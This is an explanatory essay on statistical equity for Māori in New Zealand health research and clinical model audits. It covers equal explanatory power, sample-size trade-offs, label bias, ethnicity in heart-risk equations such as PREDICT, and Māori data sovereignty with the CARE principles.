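A random sample of New Zealanders contains about five non-Māori for every Māori, so it gives more precise answers about non-Māori. Statisticians usually call the remedy "oversampling" Māori. Bridget Robson of the University of Otago's Eru Pōmare Māori Health Research Centre objected to that word in *Mana Whakamārama* (2002), a report for the Ministry of Health on sample sizes in national health surveys. Using it means treating the whole population as the standard and Māori as a minority within it. Robson argued that if Māori have rights as a people, a survey with two to five times as many Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) as Māori oversamples Pākehā.

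Robson proposed "equal explanatory power", the principle that Māori statistical needs have equal status with those of the total population. A survey should produce information about Māori that is at least as deep and broad as its information about non-Māori, and the simplest way to do this is to recruit equal numbers of each.

A Māori sample needs to be large enough to divide into subgroups, because a single Māori average can mislead. For two decades Māori went to hospital about twice as often as non-Māori, and in the early 1990s policymakers tried to discourage what they took for overuse. Researchers later compared people in equally deprived areas and found that Māori in most age groups received less hospital care than non-Māori. That comparison required enough Māori at each level of deprivation.

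The companion principle is "equal analytical power", which Robson describes as the power of definition, explanation and meaning. Analysts' experience affects how they interpret data, so she wanted Māori researchers to have a key role in every decision that shapes a study. In a bias audit, those decisions include which error to measure and whether to blame a gap on the model, the photographs or the clinic. Even an audit with thousands of Māori test cases could have no Māori researchers involved in these decisions.

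### From Te Tiriti to a sample size

Robson's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Te Tiriti is an agreement between nations of equal standing. Māori are a party to it as a people, whether they make up 5% of the population or 95%.
2. The Crown's authority to govern under Article 1 carries a duty not to disadvantage Māori, which includes not basing policy on inferior evidence about them.
3. The Crown uses surveys to make health policy.
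4. A proportional sample gives less precise and less detailed evidence about Māori than about everyone else.
5. The Crown should therefore design surveys that inform it at least as well about Māori.
6. Recruiting equal numbers is the simplest way to do this.

The fourth step is a calculation that can affect funding. Officials developing a health funding formula found no evidence that Māori patients cost more after adjusting for deprivation or low income. But they noted that their sample of Māori was small, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

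The first step is more open to dispute. Reading Te Tiriti mainly as a promise of equal rights to individuals also supports a larger Māori sample, though not necessarily one that makes up half the total. Someone with this reading could say that a proportional sample is already fair because everyone has the same chance of selection, whereas equal recruitment makes a Māori person nearly five times as likely to be selected as anyone else. But an equal chance of selection does little for patients, who benefit from knowing whether a model works for people like them. A proportional sample provides less evidence of this for Māori patients than for others.

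The last step is only a rule of thumb, because equal numbers of people do not always give equal precision. A false negative rate uses only the patients who returned to hospital. In the hospital example, these were a third of the smaller group and a fifth of the larger. If the auditor had 2,500 patients from each group, about 830 from the smaller and 515 from the larger would have returned. For equal precision with the same total, she would need about 1,900 patients from the smaller group and 3,100 from the larger. Equal totals can also leave too few older Māori, since the Māori population is younger. Robson wanted enough people from both populations in every combination of age, sex and socioeconomic status.

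### What equal recruitment costs

Suppose an auditor can afford 5,000 test cases, 17% of the population is Māori, and the model's error rate is close to 10% for everyone. The standard error of the gap is then

√(0.09 × (1/Māori cases + 1/non-Māori cases))

For a fixed total, this is smallest when the two numbers are equal. To estimate the national error rate, she has to give each group its share of the population:

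national rate = 0.17 × Māori rate + 0.83 × non-Māori rate

Without these weights, Māori would count as half the country. The table compares proportional and equal recruitment with a compromise that makes each group's sample proportional to the square root of its population.

| | Proportional | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori cases | 850 | 1,558 | 2,500 |
| Non-Māori cases | 4,150 | 3,442 | 2,500 |
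| Standard error, Māori rate | 1.03 points | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Standard error, non-Māori rate | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Standard error, gap | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Standard error, national rate | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Equal recruitment reduces the standard error of the gap by a quarter, so the smallest gap the study has an 80% chance of detecting falls from about 3.2 percentage points to 2.4. It raises the standard error of the national rate by a fifth, but this loss of precision is small in absolute terms, since the 95% interval widens only from ±0.8 points to ±1.0. Proportional sampling would require about 14,700 people to include 2,500 Māori.

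Compared with sampling equal numbers, the square-root design achieves three-quarters of the improvement in the precision of the gap estimate, with less than a quarter of the loss of precision in the national rate. It suits a survey that must also produce national totals, but it doesn't satisfy Robson's principle, because the standard error for Māori is still 50% larger than for everyone else. The case for equal numbers is stronger in a bias audit, because its purpose is to measure the gap.

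Balance alone is a poor goal. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Systemic Racism*, a 2025 US review, notes that most large health surveys have seven to ten times as many white respondents as Black ones. It suggests, among other options, balancing an existing sample by using only a random subset of the larger group. In the example of Māori and non-Māori, this would leave 850 people in each group and increase the standard error of the gap from 1.13 points to 1.46. The evidence about the two groups would be equally precise only because the evidence about non-Māori had become less precise.

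### Surveys and trials that have used the principle

Robson's centre and the Sleep/Wake Research Centre asked roughly 3,500 Māori and 3,500 non-Māori about sleep problems. They drew the sample from the electoral roll, which records Māori descent, and invited slightly more people of Māori descent because some do not identify as Māori.

The national health survey has moved only part of the way. In 2006/07 it interviewed 12,488 adults, of whom 3,160 were Māori, according to *The relationship between socially-assigned ethnicity, health and experience of racial discrimination*. That was a quarter of the sample. Clark, Templeton and McNicholas (2013), in *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand*, describe the design that followed. It took about 15% of households from electoral roll addresses where someone had reported Māori descent, and favoured areas with many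 Pacific or Asian residents. This reduced the standard errors of Māori estimates by about 10% and Pacific estimates by 14%, and increased those for the whole population by 8%. (Clark and colleagues report variances, the squares of these figures, so their percentages are about twice as large.)

A trial of a combined heart pill came closer, enrolling 257 Māori and 256 non-Māori (Selak, Crengle and colleagues, 2013, *Recruiting equal numbers of indigenous and non-indigenous participants*). Each research nurse enrolled about four Māori a month, compared with eight non-Māori, partly because the researchers had allowed time for home visits and meeting families. Māori recruitment also ran for six months longer. Even so, the planned 250 Māori gave only 62% to 69% power to detect the pill's effects on cholesterol and blood pressure among Māori alone, compared with 89% for the whole trial.

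Selak and colleagues searched medical records with broader criteria to find enough Māori. As a result, 32% of the Māori participants had a history of cardiovascular disease, compared with 59% of the others. The researchers assigned treatments at random, so this difference did not bias the comparison between the pill and usual care. But a bias audit compares the ethnic groups themselves, which can't be assigned at random. If an auditor recruited Māori patients who were healthier than the others, the model might make fewer errors on them for that reason alone.

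The principle is better established in New Zealand's research guidance than in its research practice. The National Ethics Advisory Committee gave it a section in *Māori Research Ethics* (2012), and the University of Auckland's *Clinical Interventions* guide advises researchers to consider whether they need enough power to analyse Māori outcomes independently. Yet *A systematic review of ethnic diversity in clinical trial participation in Aotearoa* (Te Paa, Kingi and colleagues, 2026) found no ethnicity data in 103 of 342 published trials. In the other trials, 2.9% of participants were recorded as Māori, but the reviewers could not classify 71% of participants, so the true share could be much higher.

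These examples come from health research, not tests of AI models. If half of the 148 volunteers in the Identity Check evaluation had been Māori, and none had failed in the end, the upper limit on the Māori failure rate would have been 4% instead of 7%.

### A people too small to supply the sample

Equal recruitment is harder when few people qualify. *Life and Living in Advanced Age* (Hayman, Kerse and colleagues, 2012) describes a plan to recruit two equal groups of very old people in one region. People aged 85 or over made up less than 0.2% of the Māori population, so the researchers recruited Māori aged 80 to 90 and non-Māori aged 85. *Sarcopenia and mortality in Indigenous and non-Indigenous New Zealand octogenarians*, a later report from the same study, explains that the researchers chose birth years with an annual death rate of roughly 10% so that the groups would be at a similar stage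 of life rather than the same age.

The study enrolled 421 Māori and 516 non-Māori. *Disentangling the varying associations between systolic blood pressure and health outcomes*, which combined the study's data with data from other studies, had usable starting data for only 226 of the Māori and 356 of the non-Māori. Researchers who want equal numbers in the analysis may therefore need to enrol more people from the minority than from the majority.

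A very small community has one statistical advantage. If an auditor wants the error rate only for the *N* people who live there now, each person she tests leaves fewer unknown cases, and the standard error shrinks:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

In an island community of 1,500, an evaluator could match the 0.60-point standard error of a sample of 2,500 by testing about 940 people, or 63% of the community. Testing everyone would eliminate sampling error. However, this finite population correction does not apply to future patients or new photographs. For those, she would still need 2,500 independent cases, more than the island could supply in one round of testing.

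### Repeated recruitment of the same families

The smaller a people is, the more often researchers ask each member to take part. Suppose ten auditors a year each need 435 people from a group. Among 932,300 Māori, they would recruit about one person in 214. In a community of 5,000, they would need to fill 4,350 places, nearly one for every resident, including children.

Surveys invite many more people than end up in the final sample. *Māori Health, Wellbeing, and Disability in Aotearoa New Zealand*, a Māori-only survey, planned at least 70,000 invitations to get about 8,000 responses.

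Researchers in Alice Springs, Australia, interviewed people about a proposed study of Aboriginal children. According to *It's gotta be done right way*, the interviewees strongly supported the idea, but nearly all said Aboriginal people were the most researched people on the planet. They saw duplicate data collection and research that led to no action as pestering overburdened families. *Aboriginal health research in the remote Kimberley* describes one response. From October 2009, a regional research committee made outside researchers explain why they needed to do their work in the Kimberley.

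Repeated recruitment may also make the data worse. In *Kuchoka*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan community, 56% of people who had repeatedly taken part in health research had research fatigue. Fatigue was associated with the number of studies they had joined and with giving answers that protected personal information. The study does not establish that fatigue caused the guarded answers, and Kenyan results may not apply to New Zealand. But if repeated testing makes people less candid or less willing to take part, a larger sample could be less accurate.

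Equal analytical power similarly burdens Māori researchers, because many projects may want to consult them at once. The ethics committee's *Research and Māori* warns against overburdening individual Māori colleagues and asks institutions to invest in their own Māori research capacity.

Auditors could reduce the burden by sharing a sample. *Establishing a Probabilistic Indigenous Survey Panel* (Ingham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes Te Ao Mārama, a Māori-governed panel chosen by random sampling and surveyed over time. The panel also supports equal analytical power, because a Māori trust looks after the data. But it has no non-Māori members, so an auditor would still need a comparable non-Māori sample. Robson warned that studying Māori in isolation encourages people to look for the causes of a disparity in Māori themselves.

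### Dozens of groups with the same claim

*Addressing significant inequity* (Pickering, Pilbrow and colleagues, 2026) extends the right to equal explanatory power to all groups defined by sex, gender, ethnicity or age. No affordable sample could satisfy every such claim. If the auditor divided her 5,000 cases equally among New Zealand's six broad ethnic groups, Māori would have 833, fewer than the 850 in a proportional sample. If she divided them equally among all 180 detailed ethnic categories, each would have about 28 cases and a standard error of 5.7 points.

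Oversampling one group can offset the oversampling of another. Clark and colleagues found that sampling more heavily in areas with many Māori almost cancelled the extra sampling of Asian people, who tend to live elsewhere. Choosing only one adult per household also increased the variance of Pacific estimates by 25%, because Pacific households are larger.

Robson's treaty argument gives Māori a right to equality that other ethnic groups do not share, which limits how many groups can use it to claim an equal sample. Pacific peoples can still rely on her other argument, that evidence dominated by the majority leads to policies that suit the majority. That argument supports a sample large enough to find a serious problem, but the sample need not be equal. The auditor could take 435 people from each of the four remaining broad groups, enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%,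 and divide the other 3,260 places equally between Māori and Europeans.

This would not settle what individual iwi are owed. Robson includes iwi among those with a right to monitor government policy, and a sample of 1,630 Māori might contain only a few people from a small iwi.

### When equal samples are out of reach

Pickering and colleagues accept that researchers often cannot recruit equal numbers, but they want small groups to have at least "meaningful" explanatory power. They recommend designing the study with the community, which may improve recruitment. They also recommend reporting effects with confidence intervals instead of calling them significant or not.

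They also point out that a small sample can miss a rare harm. Suppose a serious error affects 3 in 1,000 Māori. A test with 170 Māori has a 40% chance of including at least one such error, while a test with 500 has a 78% chance.

Researchers should decide before recruiting whether there is a biological or social reason to expect a difference between groups. If there is, Pickering and colleagues say that reason should drive recruitment. If there is not, they consider a separate analysis of a small group justified only when a very large difference would have major consequences. This advice suits drug trials better than audits of AI models. Models can fail for reasons nobody predicted, so an auditor should publish the small group's results even if she had no reason to expect a problem.

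For researchers who report p-values, the paper suggests converting them to "s-values":

*s* = −log₂(*p*)

A result with an s-value of 4 is as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin. The hospital's gap has a p-value of 0.3, which gives an s-value of 1.7, so it is weaker evidence against equal error rates than two heads in a row would be against a coin being fair.

Small samples also limit how far an auditor can adjust for other differences between patients. A common rule requires 10 to 15 events for each variable in the statistical model. The hospital model missed only four patients in the smaller group, too few to adjust that group's rate even for age. Pickering and colleagues recommend publishing the raw counts so that later researchers can combine them. If ten hospitals used the same model in the same way and each published results for ten returning patients, the combined sample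 would be 100 patients.

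## Equal error rates and equitable outcomes in health models

A larger sample makes estimates of a model's error rates more precise, but it does not correct inaccurate outcomes in the records. If those records understate one group's need for care, a model can pass every comparison of error rates and still leave members of that group untreated.

### Label bias

Label bias is an error in the outcome that developers use to train and test a model, such as when they use recorded treatment as a measure of need. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who need a heart drug, so it trains a model to predict who will receive it. Two groups of 1,000 patients each include 300 who need the drug, and those patients are equally ill in both groups. Doctors prescribe it to 240 of them in the first group, 150 in the second, and nobody else.

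Now suppose the model predicts these prescriptions perfectly, so its false negative and false positive rates are zero in both groups and its scores are perfectly calibrated. If the hospital gives the drug only to the patients the model flags, it will still miss 20% of those who need it in the first group and 50% in the second. The selection rates of 24% and 15% give an impact ratio of 0.63, which might alert an auditor. But if she trusts the prescriptions as a measure of need, she will conclude that the second group is healthier.

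A less accurate model has the same problem. If its errors depend only on whether a patient received the drug, then

share of patients in need who are missed = 1 − [*t* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *t*) × false positive rate]

where *t* is the share of patients in need whom doctors treated. With both error rates at 10%, the model misses 26% of those in need in the first group and 50% in the second. The gap is 24 percentage points, compared with 30 for the perfect model, so better predictions make the disparity worse.

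A commercial algorithm in the US chose patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, report that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They want auditors to ask who chose the model's target and why before testing how accurately the model predicts it.

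New Zealand prescribing data could bias a model in the same way. National guidelines recommend drugs to lower both blood pressure and cholesterol for most people with at least a 15% risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. In *Multimorbidity and cardiovascular prevention in primary care*, Mannheimer, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 430,286 Auckland adults without previous cardiovascular disease. Only 40% of those at high risk received both kinds of drug. Māori were less likely than Europeans to receive them at every level of risk, after adjustment for age, deprivation, diabetes and other illnesses. The study does not show how far doctors' decisions, patients' preferences or barriers to care explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a model trained to predict these prescriptions would learn to predict fewer for Māori.

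Predicting heart attacks instead would avoid part of the problem. Under-treatment leads to more heart attacks, so it would raise the group's predicted risk rather than lower it. But hospital records would still miss people who had a mild heart attack and never reached a hospital.

### Equality and equity

New Zealand's Ministry of Health distinguishes equality, which means treating people the same way, from equity, which means adapting to people's needs so they can achieve the same outcomes. Equal error rates are a form of equality. In the heart drug example, equity would require the hospital to find 60 more patients in the first group and 150 more in the second.

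Politicians and public health researchers disagree about whether ethnicity is a legitimate way to identify need. In 2024 the government directed public services to allocate help by need, not race. Papaarangi Reid, Elana Curtis, Rhys Jones and other academics objected in an editorial, *Ethnicity is an evidence-based marker of need* (2024). They compared targeting by ethnicity with breast screening, which the state funds for women over a certain age although most women never get breast cancer. Belinda Loring, who co-wrote the editorial, called ethnicity one of the strongest markers of need, according to RNZ's *Threatens to waste healthcare resources* (2024).

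The health minister at the time, Shane Reti, replied that care should depend on clinical need rather than ethnicity. The NZ Herald reported that he had already supported a decision to scrap a tool that used ethnicity as one criterion for prioritising elective surgery. Both sides therefore accept need as the standard but disagree about whether a patient's ethnicity provides information about need that other measurements miss. Researchers can partly test this with data.

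### Fairness measures on New Zealand health records

*Data and model bias in artificial intelligence for healthcare applications* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2022) applied standard fairness measures to two sets of New Zealand records. The team included clinicians and Māori researchers. One dataset covered 9,076 patients from 44 general practices. Reviewers who read the patients' notes found that health care had harmed 1,505 patients, 362 of them preventably. The other dataset covered 100 intensive care patients, 20 of whom died in hospital. The researchers trained models to predict harm, preventable harm among the harmed patients, and death in hospital.

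The researchers' main measure was disparate impact, a ratio comparing each group with New Zealand Europeans. They calculated it for both the recorded outcomes and the models' predictions, and treated ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 as acceptable. For the models that predicted harm, they also compared false positive rates and true positive rates (one minus the false negative rate).

The recorded rates of harm and death were within the acceptable range for Māori, but the rate of preventable harm was not. Dividing patients by both ethnicity and sex showed disparities for Māori men in both general practice tasks and for Māori women in intensive care. The models' predictions showed disparities even when the recorded outcomes did not. In the harm task, true positive rates were similar across ethnic groups, but false positive rates differed.

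The models appeared to give ethnicity little weight, even though their predictions differed by ethnicity. Yogarajan and colleagues suggest that the models' poor sensitivity may explain this. Other inputs, such as the number of consultations or medicines, may instead have carried much of the same information, in which case deleting the ethnicity field would have changed little.

The intensive care results are too uncertain to support a conclusion about bias. If 17 of the 100 patients were Māori, matching their share of the population, the ratio of Māori to non-Māori death rates would fall within the acceptable range only if three or four of the 17 died. Even if ethnicity made no difference, chance would put the ratio outside that range about half the time. The researchers also calculated separate ratios for each tenth of the data, which is ten patients in intensive care.

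Disparate impact is also hard to interpret as a measure of justice. If Māori patients really suffer more preventable harm, an accurate model should flag more of them, and forcing the ratio to 1 would hide the problem. Equal rates of recorded harm can also mislead, because people who could not get an appointment have no notes to review. Yogarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not capture this kind of bias, and that equal true positive rates may not produce equitable outcomes when groups have different needs.

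### Heart risk equations that include ethnicity

New Zealand's best-known example of ethnicity as a model input is PREDICT, a set of equations that general practitioners use to estimate heart risk. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2018), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, developed them from the records of 401,752 people, including about 51,000 Māori and 51,000 Pacific patients. The inputs include age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, neighbourhood deprivation and ethnicity. For each sex, the formula is

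five-year risk = 1 − *S*^exp(score)

Here *S* is the chance that a reference patient goes five years without a cardiovascular event, and the score is the sum of the contributions of the patient's characteristics. Being Māori adds 0.391 to a woman's score, so her event rate is exp(0.391), or 1.48, times that of a European woman who is otherwise the same. The multiplier is 1.34 for Māori men and about 1.2 for Pacific women and men.

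In the paper's example, a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes has a risk of 5.1%. With the same measurements, the equation would give a Māori woman a risk of 7.5% and a Pacific woman 6.2%. The difference can affect treatment. If a European woman had a risk of 11%, an otherwise identical Māori woman would have a risk of 15.8%, above the threshold at which guidelines recommend drugs for most people.

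Earlier equations that left out ethnicity had predicted risk poorly for Māori and Pacific patients. New Zealand doctors used to rely on a formula from the Framingham Heart Study in the United States, and researchers checked it against the outcomes of 59,344 New Zealanders. Among people with a predicted risk below 15%, the formula overestimated risk by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points for Europeans and underestimated it by 1.1 to 2.2 points for Māori, Pacific and Indian patients. The researchers combined these last three groups because they had too little follow-up data to analyse each one separately. New Zealand guidelines used an adjusted version of the formula, which overestimated risk for both the combined group and Europeans.

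PREDICT is much better calibrated overall. Predicted and observed risks differed by no more than half a percentage point in any tenth of the risk range, for either sex. The paper's calibration plots do not separate ethnic groups. However, each broad ethnic group has its own term in the equations, so the predicted number of events for the group should closely match the observed number in the data used to fit them. Errors within a group could still cancel out, such as overestimates for young Māori and underestimates for older Māori.

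Mehta, Jackson and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Development and validation of alternative cardiovascular risk prediction equations*. They developed similar equations for health planning from the administrative records of 1.7 million New Zealanders and found that they were well calibrated across ethnic groups. But these are a different set of equations, and the results do not establish how well either set works for a small group within the Pacific category.

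The effect of ethnicity can also change when the equations include more information. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2021), in *Cardiovascular risk prediction in type 2 diabetes before and after widespread screening*, developed separate equations for 46,652 people with diabetes, adding kidney function, body mass index and other measurements. In these equations, Māori had about the same risk as otherwise similar Europeans, and Pacific patients had about 20% lower risk. Some of the change from the general equations may be due to the different patients rather than the added measurements.

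For Pacific patients with diabetes, including ethnicity reduces the estimated risk. If a European man's estimated risk was 17%, an otherwise identical Pacific man's would be about 14%, below the threshold for recommended treatment. The adjustment may be accurate, but including ethnicity does not always direct more care to a disadvantaged group.

A risk equation cannot help people who never have a risk assessment. In a national study of 1.48 million people summarised by Maori Health Review (2025), the odds of being assessed were about a quarter lower for Māori men than for the comparison group, after adjustment for deprivation and district. An audit that includes only patients who have risk scores would miss this disparity.

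### Recent tests of clinical AI by ethnicity

Recent evaluations suggest that a medical model may not work equally well everywhere. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) found that AI was more accurate than clinicians in the country or city where it was built (82.9% versus 77.3%). Elsewhere, the AI scored 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A foreign model could likewise lose its advantage over clinicians in New Zealand, apart from any differences in its accuracy between ethnic groups.

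*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (2026), a review of 27 studies, found lower sensitivity or more missed diagnoses among minority patients in some settings. Many developers do not report the results needed to audit for these disparities. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (2026), a review of diabetes models, found that even studies with diverse participants did not report performance by ancestry. In New Zealand, *Refining predictive risk models for stroke in atrial fibrillation* (2025) found little evidence about how accurately common stroke scores predict risk for Māori and Pacific patients.

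A model that leaves out ethnicity can still be well calibrated overall. PREVENT, a set of US heart risk equations released in 2023, does not use race. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* tested it on 542,848 adults from those groups and found good overall calibration. But calibration differed notably between Asian and Pacific Islander adults, according to AJMC (2026).

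### Should ethnicity be an input?

Supporters of including ethnicity argue that it can reveal risk that other inputs miss. Pylypchuk and colleagues included ethnicity and deprivation in the 2018 equations as measures of health inequity, to help doctors find high-risk patients who might otherwise go untreated. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* found that removing race and ethnicity from a US lung cancer screening model worsened its calibration and substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening.

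Critics reply that ethnicity does not itself cause disease, and that a formula can make the effects of racism look like biology. Darshali Vyas, a US doctor quoted by the National Academies, argues that race-adjusted algorithms "propagate race-based medicine". For decades, a standard formula gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same test result. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* describes how this could delay referrals and transplants. A US task force later recommended a formula that does not use race.

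Māori practitioners made a similar objection to New Zealand's Safe Sleep Calculator, which estimates a baby's risk of sudden unexpected death. The original algorithm assigned extra risk to "non-white" babies, which the New Zealand pilot applied to Māori and Pacific babies. The practitioners said labelling babies as at risk because of their ethnicity was stigmatising and incorrect. *Development and validation of the Safe Sleep Calculator* cites research in which Māori ethnicity did not predict risk after adjustment for factors such as socioeconomic disadvantage and maternal education. The developers removed ethnicity from the risk calculation.

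*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a US calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Its developers replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension, and it performed as well as before. Removing race from this calculator is consistent with keeping ethnicity in PREDICT if ethnicity stands in for causes that developers can measure in one setting but not the other. Developers can test this by fitting a model with and without ethnicity and comparing its calibration in each ethnic group.

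In Healio's *Reexamining racial factors in clinical algorithms* (2023), the physician Helen Burstin accepts race as an input if developers include it deliberately to reduce a known inequity. This would support the Māori term in the general PREDICT equations, but it is harder to apply to the term for Pacific patients with diabetes, which lowers their estimated risk. Removing that term might get more of them treated, but it could also make the predictions less accurate and expose some patients to drugs they do not need.

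Better calibration is a reason to include ethnicity in a model only if the label is sound. In the heart drug example, doctors treated 390 of the 600 patients who needed the drug. A model given only how ill each patient was would predict a 65% chance of treatment for all 600. If it also used their group, it would predict 80% for the first group and 50% for the second. It would be better calibrated to the prescriptions, but a hospital that treated everyone above 60% would treat every patient in need in the first group and none in the second.

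### What each side needs to measure

Supporters of including ethnicity in health models mainly need evidence that the models are calibrated within each group, especially near the treatment threshold. One measure of calibration, the ratio of observed to predicted events, has a relative 95% margin of error of roughly ±1.96/√(number of events). If 1,000 people have a five-year risk of 5%, about 50 will have an event, so the margin is ±28%. Reducing it to ±10% would take about 384 events, or 7,700 people followed for five years. In an island community of 1,500 with the same risk, the margin would be ±23% even if everyone took part. Missing Māori ethnicity data in health records adds error.

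Critics need to know whether patients with equal need receive equal care. To test this, an auditor could measure the false negative rate against an independent assessment of need, such as a new examination by doctors who do not know what treatment the patient received. Detecting a large disparity would not require a large sample. Distinguishing the 20% and 50% miss rates in the example would require about 39 patients in need from each group, which means examining about 130 people per group. For a small population, these examinations could be more useful than thousands of existing records with a biased label.

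Critics who want to remove ethnicity also need evidence that it adds nothing once the model includes better measurements. A non-significant result is not enough. The data for the PREDICT diabetes equations included 3,660 Māori women, and the 95% interval for their event rate ran from 8% below to 27% above the rate for otherwise similar European women. A difference near the top of that range would change some patients' treatment. Separate equations for each ethnic group would need even more data. Te Whatu Ora's *HISO 10071 2019 CVD Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2019) reported that researchers were developing them for Māori, Pacific and South Asian people.

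A planned national register could provide much more data. The Health Research Council describes a project to assemble anonymised information on the heart and metabolic risk of every adult New Zealander and look for gaps in care. A Māori-led data sovereignty group will oversee all research in the programme.

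## Indigenous data sovereignty, the CARE principles and Te Mana Raraunga

The case for having a Māori-led group oversee the planned heart register is based on Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that data about an Indigenous people is subject to that people's laws and governance. Privacy law would not require such a group, because it protects patients as individuals.

Indigenous data, as described in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020), includes information about a people's lands and resources, its individual members, and the people as a collective, such as oral histories and clan knowledge. A satellite map of a tribe's forest would therefore count as Indigenous data even though it contains no personal records.

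### Four ideas people confuse with it

"Data sovereignty" usually means that data is subject to the law of the country where it is stored. Indigenous data sovereignty depends instead on which people the data came from, as Royal Society Te Apārangi explains, and it treats iwi and tribes as nations. Storing Māori data in New Zealand does not put it under Māori authority. It may not prevent foreign governments from accessing it either, because the 2018 US Cloud Act gives the US government access to data that American companies store anywhere in the world.

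West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, raises this concern about Te Tumu Paeroa, which administers Māori land and has agreed to use Microsoft's New Zealand data centres. Location still matters because a community can more easily control servers it owns. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of the iwi leaders' data group, has developed a storage network called Te Pā Tūwatawata to keep data at marae, the meeting grounds of Māori communities.

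Individual privacy is a narrower idea than Indigenous data sovereignty. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 has no provisions for group rights. Suppose a hospital removes the names from its records and publishes a table showing that members of one iwi miss more appointments than anyone else. The table identifies no patient, but it could damage the whole iwi's reputation, and one patient's refusal to take part would not have prevented that.

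The claim also does not depend on legal ownership. Copyright in a recording usually belongs to the person who made it, so a tribe may have no legal say over an old recording of its own songs. Advocates disagree about whether ownership is the right goal. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop in which the technologist Amber Craig presented data as a living treasure that people steward rather than own. But Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) includes ownership among the matters in which Māori have inherent rights.

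Data governance is the set of roles and rules for managing data. A hospital could have secure servers, accurate records and clear responsibilities without giving Māori any say. In *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025), Kukutai, a demographer and founding member of Te Mana Raraunga, distinguishes Māori data sovereignty, which is the right, from Māori data governance, which puts that right into practice. She adds that only Māori can exercise Māori data sovereignty. A hospital can therefore hand decisions over to Māori, but any decisions it makes on their behalf are not an exercise of that sovereignty.

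### Past harms and the UN declaration

The movement began partly as a response to how outsiders had collected data. Royal Society Te Apārangi describes researchers who took samples and knowledge from Indigenous peoples without consent, credited the wrong people and shared the results freely. Governments also did harm through the statistics they chose to collect, which often focused on disadvantage and encouraged officials to see Indigenous people themselves as the problem.

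The benefits have also been uneven. In *Māori Data Governance Model*, Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023) point out that Māori are more likely than other groups to deal with government agencies, and so appear in more of the agencies' datasets. Yet agencies seldom collect the information Māori organisations need for their own planning.

In 2007 the United Nations adopted its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which New Zealand endorsed in 2010. Supporters of data sovereignty derive their claim from it roughly as follows:

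1. Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination and self-government (Articles 3 and 4).
2. A people cannot govern itself effectively if others control the information about its members, lands and resources.
3. Indigenous peoples therefore have a right to authority over that information.

The second step clearly supports a right to obtain data, but less clearly supports a right to control how others use it. An iwi could plan its own clinics from a copy of the hospital's figures, whatever the hospital did with the originals. Supporters can reply that officials use the originals to make policy for the iwi's members, so a copy gives the iwi information but little influence. Article 31 supports control over some data more directly, because it covers cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. This includes data such as a recorded chant, but applies less well to a blood test.

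UN bodies have since made the link to data explicit. Kukutai cites a 2018 report by the UN's expert on privacy that called on governments and companies to recognise Indigenous peoples' inherent sovereignty over data about them. She also cites a 2025 study by the UN's expert body on Indigenous rights that described the right to data as a fundamental human right. Both documents strengthen the political case, but neither they nor the declaration is a binding treaty.

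### Can data be a taonga?

The argument that Te Tiriti protects Māori data depends on the data being a taonga, which the Waitangi Tribunal has only partly supported. In 2011 it concluded that the Māori language and *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge) are taonga that the Crown must actively protect. In a 2021 report on a trade agreement, it added that digital regulation could affect the integrity of the Māori knowledge system. But Kukutai and colleagues acknowledge that the report did not specify which kinds of data are taonga in their own right.

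Unlike a patient's cholesterol reading, a digital copy of an iwi's genealogies is plainly mātauranga. Kukutai and colleagues address this difference by arguing that data also includes other knowledge Māori need to exercise authority, care for their environment and maintain relationships across generations. On this view, a table of heart disease rates can be a taonga because of what an iwi can do with it. The argument is easier to accept for the table than for a single reading, although the table could not exist without the readings.

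Some government guidance already uses this language. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Māori data* tells agencies that data is a taonga "to Māori" and that the Crown has a responsibility to protect all taonga. This wording acknowledges a duty of care, but not final Māori authority over the data agencies hold.

### CARE and FAIR

Many scientists follow the FAIR principles, published in 2016, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. An archive might give a plant genome a permanent identifier, a standard file format and a clear licence. None of this would show whether the people who supplied the plant had consented or benefited.

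Indigenous researchers and their allies took up this problem at a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana. They compared existing frameworks and decided that the mainstream ones already dealt adequately with the data itself, so they wrote principles about people and purpose instead. The four CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, each with three sub-principles.

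Collective benefit means the data should support inclusive development and innovation, better governance and citizen engagement, and equitable outcomes. The tribe could use the results to plan a new water supply, let residents check whether its council was maintaining the wells, and connect the worst-served households first.

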